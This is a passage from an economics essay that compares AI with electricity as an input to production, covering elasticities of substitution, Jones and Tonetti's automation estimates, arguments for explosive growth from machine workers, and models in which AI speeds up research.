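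At $\sigma=0.8$, the same two shares allow output to rise by at most 8% for the smaller share and 39 times for the larger. Output approaches the larger limit much more slowly, and a thousandfold increase in the input with the larger share multiplies output by only about 15.

| Cost share of the input that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the software industry) | +0.9% | +2% | +8% |
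| 4% (electricity) | +1.8% | +4% | +18% |
| One third (work done at a computer) | +19% | +50% | 5 times |
| 60% (all labour) | +48% | 2.5 times | 39 times |

### Infinite software and everything else people do

Charles Jones's remark that infinite software would make Americans only about 2% richer matches the first row of this table at $\sigma=0.5$, the only value where the gain roughly equals the share. On his slides, Jones states a general rule that an infinite amount of one task raises GDP by that task's share. The preferred value in his paper with Tonetti is 0.3, which lowers the gain to below 1%. At 0.75, the gain would be about 6%.

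The 2% figure comes from the publishing industry, which includes software companies. It leaves out programmers who write in-house code for banks, manufacturers and government departments. Counting them would raise both the share and the gain, though hardly enough to change the conclusion.

Jones and Tonetti also try a much larger case, in which AI does everything that a remote worker with a computer could do. They use the rule of thumb that labour earns about two thirds of GDP and assume that half of this, or a third of GDP, pays for such work. At $\sigma=0.3$, making that work infinitely productive raises GDP by about 19% (their text rounds it down to 18%). Conversable Economist reports the same 19% from Jones's published essay, but for an AI that replaces half of all inputs. For half of all inputs, the formula gives 35% at $\sigma=0.3$ and gives 19% only if $\sigma$ is about 0.2, so perhaps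 the half was meant to be half of labour.

Labour's whole share is an upper limit on what software alone could replace. Wages pay people to lift patients, fit pipes, cook and drive as well as to write and calculate. Replacing the physical work takes robots, which need metal, factories and electricity, and these stay scarce after cognitive work has become cheap. In some jobs, the customer is also paying for a person. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, gives the example of chess, which is more popular than ever although a phone can beat the best human player. Software can also improve the use of buildings and machines, for instance by scheduling them better, but it doesn't replace them.

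These ceilings are too low in one respect, because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the people whose work AI takes over did nothing else. If they and their equipment could move without loss to the remaining two thirds of the economy, output of those tasks would rise by half, and the total gain at $\sigma=0.3$ would be about 79% rather than the formula's 19%. Retraining takes time, so the short-run gain is probably closer to 19%, but over decades it could move a good way towards 79%. The accumulation of capital, and possibly of machine workers, is a separate source of growth.

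### What happened to computing's share

Computers offer the best historical check on this reasoning, because they became abundant faster than anything else the economy buys. A desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. In Jones and Tonetti's data, from official US statistics, the share of private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. In the San Francisco talk, Jones instead gave computers' share of GDP, which rose from 2.5% to 3.1% in the 1990s and then fell to 2%. The quantity of computing rose enormously, but its price fell faster, so its share of the economy fell, as one would expect if $\sigma$ is below 1.

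Income went instead to whatever computers could not supply. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". This is a version of Baumol's cost disease, in which industries whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of spending because everyone still needs them, and the average growth rate falls towards theirs. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift took 20 percentage points off the total rise in American productivity between 1948 and 2014.

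In the 1990s, though, computers were also getting cheaper very quickly, yet their share rose, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the story. This was probably because firms found new uses for them, such as e-mail and online shops. An input that takes on more tasks can gain share even while its price falls sharply. The share then depends on how fast machines get cheaper and how fast new uses for them appear, and AI is bringing new uses quickly. Jones and Tonetti's series also relies on statistics published in 2024, so it can include little of what companies have since spent on AI data centres.

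### Small inputs that are expensive to lose

Baqaee and Farhi use electricity and the retailer Walmart to argue against Hulten's theorem. Both have sales of about 4% of American GDP, so the theorem implies that losing 10% of either would reduce GDP by the same amount. But if Walmart closed, its customers would go to another shop, whereas a power failure would force most other businesses to stop. Firms can usually replace others in their own industry but mostly can't replace those in other industries. The studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite find elasticities of substitution between industries well below 1, and in some cases close to zero, over the few years of a business cycle.

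When $\sigma$ is below 1, cutting an input can lower output much more than a proportional increase raises it. With the 2% input at $\sigma=0.5$, ten times as much raised output by 1.8%, but a tenth as much would lower it by 15%. If $\sigma$ were exactly 1, the gain and the loss would both be a little under 5%.

The oil crises of the 1970s show how losing an input can lower output. Baqaee describes how the Arab embargo, coordinated action by the oil exporters' cartel OPEC and the Iranian Revolution pushed world oil sales from 2% of GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. People could not quickly do without oil, so they paid far more for less of it, and by 1980 a further loss of supply did four times as much damage as one of the same size would have done in 1972. Hulten's theorem, applied with the pre-crisis oil share, gives a loss of 0.23% of world output from the shocks. Baqaee and Farhi's formula,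 which also uses the observed rise in the share, gives 0.61%. The midpoint of the 1972 and 1980 shares is about 5%, or two and a half times the starting share, which is close to the ratio between the two estimates.

An AI service could come to matter in the same way. A bank that spends 1% of its budget on AI and has let its human fraud analysts go could lose far more than 1% of its business in a week without the service. Karpathy's comparison of language models with the power grid is strongest here. But such dependence doesn't imply large future gains, because the low elasticity that makes losing an input so damaging also means that extra amounts of it add almost nothing to output. Electricity is indispensable, yet at any elasticity in the table, an unlimited supply would raise output by less than a fifth.

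### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reached a similar idea by asking what very capable AI could achieve. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with the returns to labour or capital that economists study. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, and once the planes run out, more pilots don't help much. He listed things that could limit progress in the same way once intelligence is plentiful. Cells grow and experiments run at their own speed, some questions can't be answered without data that nobody has yet collected, and laws and habits slow down the use of new ideas. Physics also sets limits that more intelligence can't change.

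Amodei still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argued that obstacles limit what intelligence can achieve in the short run, but that a clever enough researcher can get around many of them over time by designing faster experiments or learning more from existing data. Jones uses Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" for the faster of his two scenarios, though he expects weak links to hold the geniuses back for some time.

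In 2025, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, formalized the idea of limited returns. Their model divides the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which decides how to act well. The two sectors are complements, so $\sigma$ is below 1. Computing power gets cheaper much faster than buildings and machines, so intelligence grows faster than physical capacity. Output then approaches a ceiling that depends on the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

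In the production function above, the returns to intelligence fall quickly. If intelligence accounts for a third of the economy and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in intelligence with nothing else changed raises output by 43%, and no increase in intelligence alone could raise it by more than 50%. After the tenfold increase, one more unit of intelligence adds only about 2% as much output as it did at the start. At that point, a company should gain more from another robot or building permit than from more AI.

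The result holds for a given stock of physical capacity, and the most contentious assumption is that AI does little to enlarge that stock. If cheap intelligence leads to cheap robots, the limit that physical capacity places on output also rises, and saturation lasts only until the next round of improvements. If robots turn out to be slow to build and expensive to maintain, saturation could last a long time.

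### Whether the share of tasks is the main difference

These calculations suggest that machine intelligence differs from electricity chiefly in how much of the economy's work it can do. Making electricity unlimited raises output by 4% at $\sigma=0.5$, while making computer-based work unlimited raises it by 50%. At its present 4% share, electricity could match that only if $\sigma$ were above 0.9, far outside the usual estimates.

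The comparison is flawed because it sets electricity's share of the economy today against a share that AI may reach in future. In 1880 electricity accounted for almost none of the economy, and applying Hulten's theorem then would have led to the conclusion that improving it was pointless. A new input is worth more than its first sales. Baqaee and several co-authors found direct evidence of this among Belgian manufacturers. When new suppliers worth 1% of a firm's purchases appeared, its costs per unit fell by about 0.3%, although in a fully competitive model the effect should be zero. Supplier turnover could plausibly account for about half of Belgian productivity growth between 2002 and 2018.

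A fairer comparison would count the tasks that power and machinery eventually took over. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this by having OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the tasks each sector has always had to do and judge how far machines were doing them in different years. In American private business, the automated share of tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculated that if machines had improved as they did but had taken on no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. This supports the idea that the range of tasks matters most, since better machines doing the same tasks soon stop adding much.

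This finding also weakens the contrast with electricity. Machines took over nearly half of the tasks in American business during those 73 years, and income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. If AI takes over the rest at the same speed, growth might look ordinary in the meantime. On this evidence, AI would be different if it took over tasks faster or took over the last of them.

The evidence, however, is fragile in Jones and Tonetti's own checks. They call the use of an AI model to measure automation "heroic". With $\sigma$ at 0.1 the lost growth falls to 57%, and at 0.5 it rises to 134%, so productivity would have declined. If tasks passed to machines at only half the measured rate, the estimated lead of machines over workers in private business shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and they report no figure for lost growth. They also work with a fixed list of tasks.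 A tractor counts as a better way to do the old job of tilling the soil, so the framework has no natural place for a product that creates new kinds of work.

The most serious objection concerns the value of $\sigma$. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which average about 0.3 in a review of many studies and are 0.4 to 0.5 in one recent paper and 0.5 to 0.7 in another. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because firms can also respond to a change in wages by automating more tasks. Their argument seems sound, but the range is still wide, and the value of $\sigma$ matters more when the input's share is larger. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the gain from unlimited software from 2% to 8%, which would be hard to notice over a decade of ordinary growth. If all labour were unlimited, the same change in $\sigma$ would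 mean that output rose to 39 times its original level instead of 2.5 times.

In the most extreme case in Jones and Tonetti's paper, AI and robots do 95% of the economy's work, measured by cost, with infinite productivity, and people must always do the other 5%. Jones and Tonetti suggest tasks such as calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. At $\sigma=0.3$ output rises to 3.6 times its former level. At 0.5 it rises to 20 times, and at 0.8 to 160,000 times. The last number is not credible, because it comes from applying a formula fitted to small historical changes to a change of unlimited size. The smaller numbers come from the same formula, so they are also open to doubt.

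Intelligence may also be able to change $\sigma$ by making scarce inputs easier to replace, which electricity cannot do. When copper is scarce, an engineer can redesign a motor to use aluminium, and when surgeons are scarce, someone may find a drag-free alternative such as a drug that makes the operation unnecessary. If AI becomes good at such work, $\sigma$ could rise as AI spreads, and estimates from twentieth-century data would understate the gains. But most scarce things may be scarce for reasons that redesign can't change, such as the supply of land in central London or a patient's wish to see a human doctor. Existing estimates can't be used to tell which is true, because they come from decades in which people did nearly all the redesigning.

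## Whether machine intelligence replaces labour or assists it

A factory owner can use savings to buy a second lathe, but not to create a second machinist. Raising and training one takes about twenty years, and families in rich countries don't have more children when output rises. In standard models of economic growth, labour therefore limits how fast output grows.

Economists call an input accumulable if people can enlarge its stock by reinvesting what they produce. Lathes, buildings, computers and power stations are all accumulable. In the usual textbook form, output is

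$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha},$$

where $K$ is the stock of machines and buildings, $L$ is the number of workers, $A$ is productivity and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by 32%. The cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles, though. After enough doublings, replacement uses up everything people save, and from then on output per person grows only if $A$ does.

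Electricity raised productivity ($A$) and made capital ($K$) more useful, but it did not change the supply of labour ($L$). An electric loom let one weaver do the work of many, but a mill that bought twice as many looms still had to find people to run them.

Labour was once easier to accumulate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that for most of history extra output fed extra people, who produced more and had more ideas. On his figures, the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The ancient figures are rough, so the exact shape of this acceleration is uncertain. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. That broke the feedback loop, and growth there settled at about 2% a year per person. Davidson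 argues that AI able to do people's work would restore the loop, because extra output would pay for extra AI systems.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls machine intelligence "artificial labour". In the paper, it resembles labour in production because it does tasks that would otherwise need a person, and it resembles capital in ownership because its owner can buy more of it.

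### A machine worker that pays for its own copies

Suppose that a machine worker costs $50,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year after running costs. (Both figures are invented.) If the owner reinvests a quarter of the earnings, each machine pays for a quarter of another one every year, so the stock grows by 25% a year. A firm that starts with 100 machine workers has 195 after three years and nearly 8,700 after twenty. Even without new inventions, an economy made up of such machines would grow at 25% a year, just under the usual threshold for explosive growth.

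More generally, the stock grows at the rate

$$g = \frac{s\,e}{c}-\delta,$$

where $e$ is a machine's yearly earnings, $c$ its cost, $s$ the share of earnings that the owner reinvests and $\delta$ the fraction of machines that wear out each year. The example left out wear. If a fifth of the machines need replacing every year, growth drops from 25% to 5%, and doubling takes 14 years. AI chips go out of date quickly, so this matters.

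The example also assumed that the thousandth machine earns as much as the first. That assumption fails if the work depends on something that stays scarce, such as land. If land accounts for 20% of income, its supply is fixed, and everything else grows in proportion to the machines, then each doubling of the number of machines cuts a machine's earnings by about 13%.

| Machine workers (start = 1) | Yearly earnings of each | Growth of the stock |
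|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 25% |
| 10 | $31,500 | 16% |
| 100 | $19,900 | 10% |
| 1,000 | $12,600 | 6% |

Without the scarce land, the stock grows a hundredfold in about 21 years. With it, the same growth takes more than 30.

Human approval can be a much tighter limit than land. If a person must approve everything the machines do, and one person can keep up with 20 machines, then a twenty-first machine per person adds no output. After that, machine work grows only as fast as people learn to approve more of it, or as rules stop requiring their approval. Energy is a looser limit because savings can buy power stations, although these take years to plan and build.

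### The case for explosive growth

The earliest formal version of the argument that still gets much use is a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* takes as its starting point. Automating a task means doing it with capital instead of labour, so automation raises capital's share $\alpha$. Output per person then grows in the long run at

$$g_y=\frac{g_A}{1-\alpha},$$

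where $g_A$ is the growth rate of productivity. The multiplier appears because a gain in productivity raises output, some of the extra output buys machines, and these raise output again by $\alpha$ times as much as the first round, and so on. If productivity grows at 1.2% a year and capital's share is 0.4, income per person grows at 2%. At a share of 0.8 it grows at 6%, and at 0.96 it reaches 30%. When the share reaches 1 the rounds no longer fade, and the economy behaves like the stock of machine workers.

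Automation continued throughout the twentieth century, but neither growth nor capital's share of income rose as Zeira's formula implies. Aghion, Jones and Jones therefore revised his model so that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. If machines take over a constant fraction $\theta$ of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person eventually grows at $\theta/(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With $\theta$ at 1% and $\sigma$ at 0.5, growth is 2% a year. The share of tasks done by people falls towards zero, yet labour keeps about two thirds of income, because the remaining tasks are essential and the whole workforce moves into them. At the same $\sigma$, growth of 30% would require machines to take over 15% of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones, in slides of October 2025 also called *Artificial Intelligence and Economic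 Growth*, cautions that the steady rate appears only as automation nears completion, so it may not describe today's economies.

Most models in which growth comes from accumulating capital require capital and labour to be easy substitutes. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) avoids this requirement. In its model, capital and labour can be complements at any given moment, but more data and capital let firms automate more tasks, until capital does nearly everything. Data or capital alone produces finite growth, but together they reinforce each other without limit.

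Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, estimated what a machine worker would have to cost. In the calculation that concerns labour alone, they hold technology constant and let the economy divide its savings between AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

$$\bar c \le s^{10/7}\times \$150{,}000,$$

where $\bar c$ is the cost of a system that does one average worker's job and $s$ is the share of output that the economy saves. At a savings rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. The invented $50,000 worker would need a savings rate of 46%, higher than most countries have ever managed.

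Erdil and Besiroglu based their own cost estimate on the human brain, which is commonly guessed to perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, that much computing also costs about $15,000 per worker, so their machine worker only just passes the test. If the brain is ten times as fast, the cost rises to $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They note that hardware prices have been halving every two and a half years, which would erase a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. The calculation still assumes software that uses its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and it ignores depreciation. If chips and machines lost 30% of their value a year, the savings rate would have to be 40%.

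Another of their arguments doesn't require machines to do everything. If a tenth of all tasks stayed with people and $\sigma$ were 0.5, unlimited machine work on the rest would raise output a hundredfold, because displaced workers would move into the remaining tasks. Growth would average 30% a year if that rise took about 18 years, and 6% a year if it took 80.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, built these ideas into a simulation and described it in *GATE* (2025). In the simulation, investment in chips and research builds a stock of computing power. Some of that power trains larger models, which can do more tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers" on the tasks already automated. Output depends on a bundle of labour tasks, physical capital and a fixed factor such as land. Productivity $A$ stays constant, so AI affects output only by adding to the supply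 of labour. A single imaginary planner sets the world's investment to maximise people's consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated roughly 50% to 70%. They then added frictions: workers who cannot change tasks, investors unsure how far automation will go, and developers who capture only part of the value of their research. With these frictions, growth was still 12% when 40% of tasks had been automated.

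Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the simulation has already failed one check. Its default settings put growth at 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They also put optimal AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, a quarter of world output, when actual investment was a small fraction of that. Adding frictions reduced the optimal figure only to about 15% of output. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity or the simulation leaves out something they can see. Potlogea and Ho lean slightly towards the first explanation but can't identify the cause of the gap. Since the early growth in GATE comes largely from this investment, the 20% figure deserves similar doubt.

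### Robots, energy, rules and human company

GATE also doesn't model physical work separately. Epoch AI concedes in its launch post, *GATE* (2025), that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, although many jobs would in practice require robots. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their $15,000 figure, and cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot. Adding a robot at that price to every machine worker would push the savings rate needed for explosive growth above 80%. That is too pessimistic for an economy full of desk jobs, and robots would probably become cheaper if firms bought millions of them. But it suggests that the cost of robots could matter more than the cost of the AI itself.

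Their reply to the objection about robots is mainly about timing. Even if the hardest tasks needed ten billion times as much computing to automate as the first economically important ones, they think better hardware, better software and larger budgets would close the gap within 30 to 40 years. The last tasks are the most valuable because they hold back all the others, so steady automation would produce slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. This is a good reason to doubt that slow early growth means growth will stay slow, but it holds only if machines eventually take over the last tasks.

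Energy and land seem less likely to impose an early limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover some 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Output could grow roughly a hundredfold before either ran out, even if nobody learned to use them more efficiently. It is less clear how fast anyone could mine the copper, string the power lines and put up the buildings. China grew by around 10% a year during its catch-up, and by nearly 15% in its best years. The whole world would have to sustain twice the growth rate of China's best year. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is within reach if AI helps with the construction, though no country has come close.

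On regulation, they expect governments to control AI imperfectly, about as well as they have controlled nuclear weapons, because the rewards for defecting are so large. During the industrial revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament had given up the bans by the 1840s. But those bans were meant to keep a technology inside one country. A rule that a doctor must sign each prescription, or a judge each verdict, is easier to enforce because hospitals and courts operate openly. Such rules would make human approval a scarce input, like the one that stopped the growth of machine work in the example.

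People may also continue to prefer humans for some services, as spectators do in chess and patients may in therapy. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5% to 10% of present tasks. With $\sigma$ set at about 0.7, their estimate still allows output to grow more than a thousandfold. This result depends heavily on $\sigma$: if it were 0.3, keeping 10% of tasks human would limit the gain to about 27 times. A 27-fold rise would be extraordinary, but it would count as explosive growth only if it came within about 13 years.

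Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But if each had a 10% chance of preventing it and the objections were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one did. They reply that the objections are not independent, because AI clever enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

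### A tool for the mind

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that AI replaces workers. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks this may be wrong. In Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, written in late 2024 when OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was new, he observed that AI's promoters and critics both picture it as a "human remover". Power looms and steam shovels took over certain tasks but needed operators, and after centuries of automation most people in rich countries still have jobs. Smith suggests that AI may be more like a machine tool for the mind.

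Smith uses four effects that the economist Daron Acemoglu distinguished. AI can replace people in a task, make them more productive at it, improve what machines already do, or create tasks that nobody did before. Smith thinks that entrepreneurs neglect the last, because a job that doesn't exist yet is harder to picture than a machine doing an existing one. In his main example, electrification, factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, but a great deal after rearranging their factories around many small motors. The new layout created work for machine operators, production planners and quality inspectors.

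If Smith is right, the calculation for machine workers does not apply. An accountant with a good AI assistant may do the work of two, but a second copy of the same assistant adds little, and a tenth adds nothing. The number of accountants limits the gain, just as the number of weavers limited the gain from looms. Investing savings in assistants then raises output per worker once, possibly by a lot, and further growth depends on better assistants.

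Some of the evidence in Smith's essay is out of date. He cited a failed trial of AI at McDonald's drive-throughs and put OpenAI's annual revenue at $5 billion, but that revenue has since grown several times over. His claim that models make kinds of errors that more computing won't remove is still contested. If it is true, people and machines will still be good at different things.

A machine can also replace and assist the same worker. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, a machine and a worker are perfect substitutes within a single task, while different tasks are complements. Software that takes over a bookkeeper's ledgers replaces her at that task but makes the hours she spends advising clients more valuable. Firms automate a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the person, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes as the machine improves further. A worker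 can therefore experience years of replacement as assistance, as long as some essential task is left for her to do.

Smith has also argued that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did everything better. Computing power and energy are limited, so their owners would use them where they earn the most and leave the rest to people, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary. This protects wages only while machine workers are scarce. In the example, the owner could always build another one for $50,000, so a worker whose job a machine could do would struggle to charge more than the machine costs.

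### Young workers and unread code

The best-known evidence that AI replaces labour concerns people at the start of their careers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated "Canaries", the Stanford study they began in 2025. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Even so, the update's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

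The 19% is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five has lost a job. Critics of the original study pointed to other causes, chiefly the rise in interest rates from 2022 and the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom, both of which hurt junior programmers in particular. The study compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole firm equally but can't fully remove the effect of a shock that falls on beginners. The gap also fits both sides of the argument, because an AI that replaces junior staff and assists senior staff would produce it.

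Software gives a more direct measure of output, because every change to a program leaves a record. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still had to review the code, decide what was worth building and find users for it. This pattern looks much more like the twenty-machines-per-person example than like a self-multiplying workforce. It could change if AI learns to review code too, or if companies reorganise as factories once did. A figure from one industry is also weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

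### Why motors left growth at 2%

Electric motors lifted, pumped and carried in factories, and washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over much of the housework, yet growth in American income per person stayed near 2% a year. A sceptic can reasonably ask why AI would speed up growth when these machines did not.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the precedent makes acceleration improbable for almost any new technology, including cheap fusion power. They treat AI differently because labour is the one major input that savings have not been able to increase. Motors replaced muscle in some tasks and freed people for others, but they did not add to the number of workers. In Aghion, Jones and Jones's formula, growth likewise stays steady if machines take over a constant 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, however many they have already taken.

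GDP doesn't count unpaid work such as housework. When a washing machine saved a family a day's labour each week, measured output rose only if someone spent that day in paid work. The 2% therefore leaves out part of electricity's benefit, and GDP will likewise leave out part of AI's benefit if people use it mainly to save time on unpaid chores.

The answer to the sceptic works only for AI that can do nearly everything. If AI leaves people some essential tasks and takes over others at the historical pace, the motor is the right comparison. Jones and Tonetti simulated that case, including the ways automation speeds up research, and growth reached just 2.5% a year by 2075. In their fastest scenario, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth then explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

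## Whether the service can speed up invention, including its own improvement

A machine worker that drives a lorry adds one driver's output to the economy. One that does research might also discover how to build better machine workers, which could make growth self-reinforcing, an effect few inventions have had on their own.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by how long they raise productivity growth. Its example of a one-time gain is the light bulb. Suppose electric light lets a country's workers produce 2% more, and workplaces take twenty years to install it. Output grows about 0.1 percentage points a year faster until every workplace has it. Growth then returns to its old rate, but output stays 2% higher than it would have been without electric light.

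Their example of a general-purpose technology is the dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electric current. The switch to electric motors, the later rearrangement of factories and the steady improvement of the equipment each raised growth temporarily, as the light bulb had. Because these effects overlapped, growth stayed higher for longer.

Tools of invention, such as the compound microscope, make research more productive by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation. Baily and colleagues expect such tools to produce a lasting increase in growth, because they lower the cost of later discoveries.

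"Generative AI at the Crossroads" concludes that generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code or chemical structures, is both a "dynamo", a technology that spurs innovation across the economy, and a "microscope", a tool that makes research more productive. The evidence for the second claim comes from patents, company earnings calls, the topics of people's queries, and case studies of finance, health care, information services and power generation. The paper calls the results encouraging but doesn't forecast growth. That seems right, since the evidence is mostly qualitative and dates from mid-2025 or earlier. Classifying AI as a microscope also leaves open how large the effect is, because the label fits a tool that makes researchers 1% more productive as well as one that doubles their output.

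### Electricity and telephones in the laboratory

Communication networks meet this definition easily, since communication among researchers is one of the four improvements it lists. A chemist who can read a rival's results on the day they appear wastes less time repeating them. Electricity contributes less directly. It powers laboratory refrigerators, pumps, electron microscopes and computers. Baily and colleagues also list industrial processes that reliable electricity made possible, including producing hydrogen by electrolysis, recycling scrap steel in arc furnaces and making computer chips, which go into the computers researchers now use every day.

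So AI would not be the first widely sold service to help people invent things. Electricity and telecommunications made researchers more productive, but the number of researchers still depended on how many people trained for the work and how many salaries someone would pay. If an AI system can do research itself, a laboratory can add research effort by buying chips, or by improving the software so that the same chips do more.

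### The idea production function

Economists describe this difference with an idea production function, in a form that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{\varphi}R^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $dA/dt$ is the rate at which new ones arrive, and $R$ is research effort. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help and negative if people found the easy ideas first. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.

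A better research tool multiplies the right-hand side by a constant. If a new microscope doubles the number of ideas each researcher has, the stock of ideas grows twice as fast at first. When $\varphi$ is below 1, however, growth drifts back towards a rate that depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and the stock of ideas ends up larger by a factor of $2^{1/(1-\varphi)}$. Jones and Tonetti set $\varphi$ at −2, based on research on how much harder new ideas have become to find. At that value, doubling every researcher's productivity eventually adds only 26% to the stock of ideas. In this model, a single better research tool therefore gives a one-time gain, as the light bulb did. The lasting rise in growth that Baily and colleagues expect would need a $\varphi$ close to 1 or a steady supply of better research tools.

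An AI that does the research changes the equation, because $R$ then responds to $A$. Suppose the ideas are ways to make AI software more efficient, and the laboratory's hardware stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$ and

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\varphi+\lambda}.$$

Each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{1-\varphi-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

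The threshold lies at 1 because each doubling needs twice as many new ideas as the last. If $\varphi+\lambda=1.2$, doubling $A$ makes ideas arrive 2.3 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the sum is 0.8, ideas arrive 1.74 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 15% longer. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

| If the first doubling takes one year | φ + λ = 1.2 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 0.8 |
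|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth doubling takes | 0.29 years | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) take | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

With a sum of 1.2, the doublings come so quickly that the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. Real software cannot improve infinitely, so some limit missing from the formula must apply before then. With a sum of 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last. A thousandfold improvement in twenty years would still be remarkable, so a research loop below the threshold could matter a great deal to an economy before progress became very slow.

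When people do all the research, research effort $R$ doesn't depend on the level of technology $A$, so only $\varphi$ determines how existing technology affects further progress. Estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors put $\varphi$ well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed ever more researchers.

### What automation contributed after 1950

New ideas have long led to machines that help produce more ideas, at least to a small extent. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much growth depended on one part of this feedback loop, the transfer of tasks from people to machines.

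Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They split this into a baseline, which covers workers getting better at their tasks and every source of growth other than machines, and a boost from machines improving faster than workers:

$$g_{A}=\underbrace{-0.1\%}_{\text{baseline}}+\underbrace{0.35}_{\text{capital's share}}\times\underbrace{3.6\%}_{\text{machines' lead}}\approx 1.2\%.$$

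Here $g_A$ is total factor productivity growth, and 0.35 is capital's average share of income over the period. The baseline is about zero, so nearly all the growth came from the boost.

This split explains why they find that 87% of the growth would have disappeared if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950. The work machines already did would have become very cheap, but people would still have needed everything else, so capital's share of income would have shrunk almost to nothing. Machines' faster improvement would then have added little to productivity growth, which would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower.

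The loss is smaller in individual industries. If automation had stopped in 1987, car makers would have lost 57% of their productivity growth, retailers and software publishers 50%, and computer makers 20%. Part of the difference is that the effects of a freeze in 1987 have had less time to build up than those of a freeze in 1950. If automation had stopped in 1950, farming would have lost only 28%, mainly because machines already earned a large share of farm income.

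Jones and Tonetti's second answer is that automation contributed nothing to growth, because a firm saves no money at the moment it switches from worker to machine. They compare the question to asking how much growth comes from new companies. The answer is very little if Apple counts as new only in its first year, and nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new. Both answers are correct, and "due to automation" likewise has no single meaning.

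The counterfactual also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly with no prospect of giving them new work, which seems unlikely, as Jones and Tonetti partly concede. It further assumes that firms automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this second assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as inverting a large matrix, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines.

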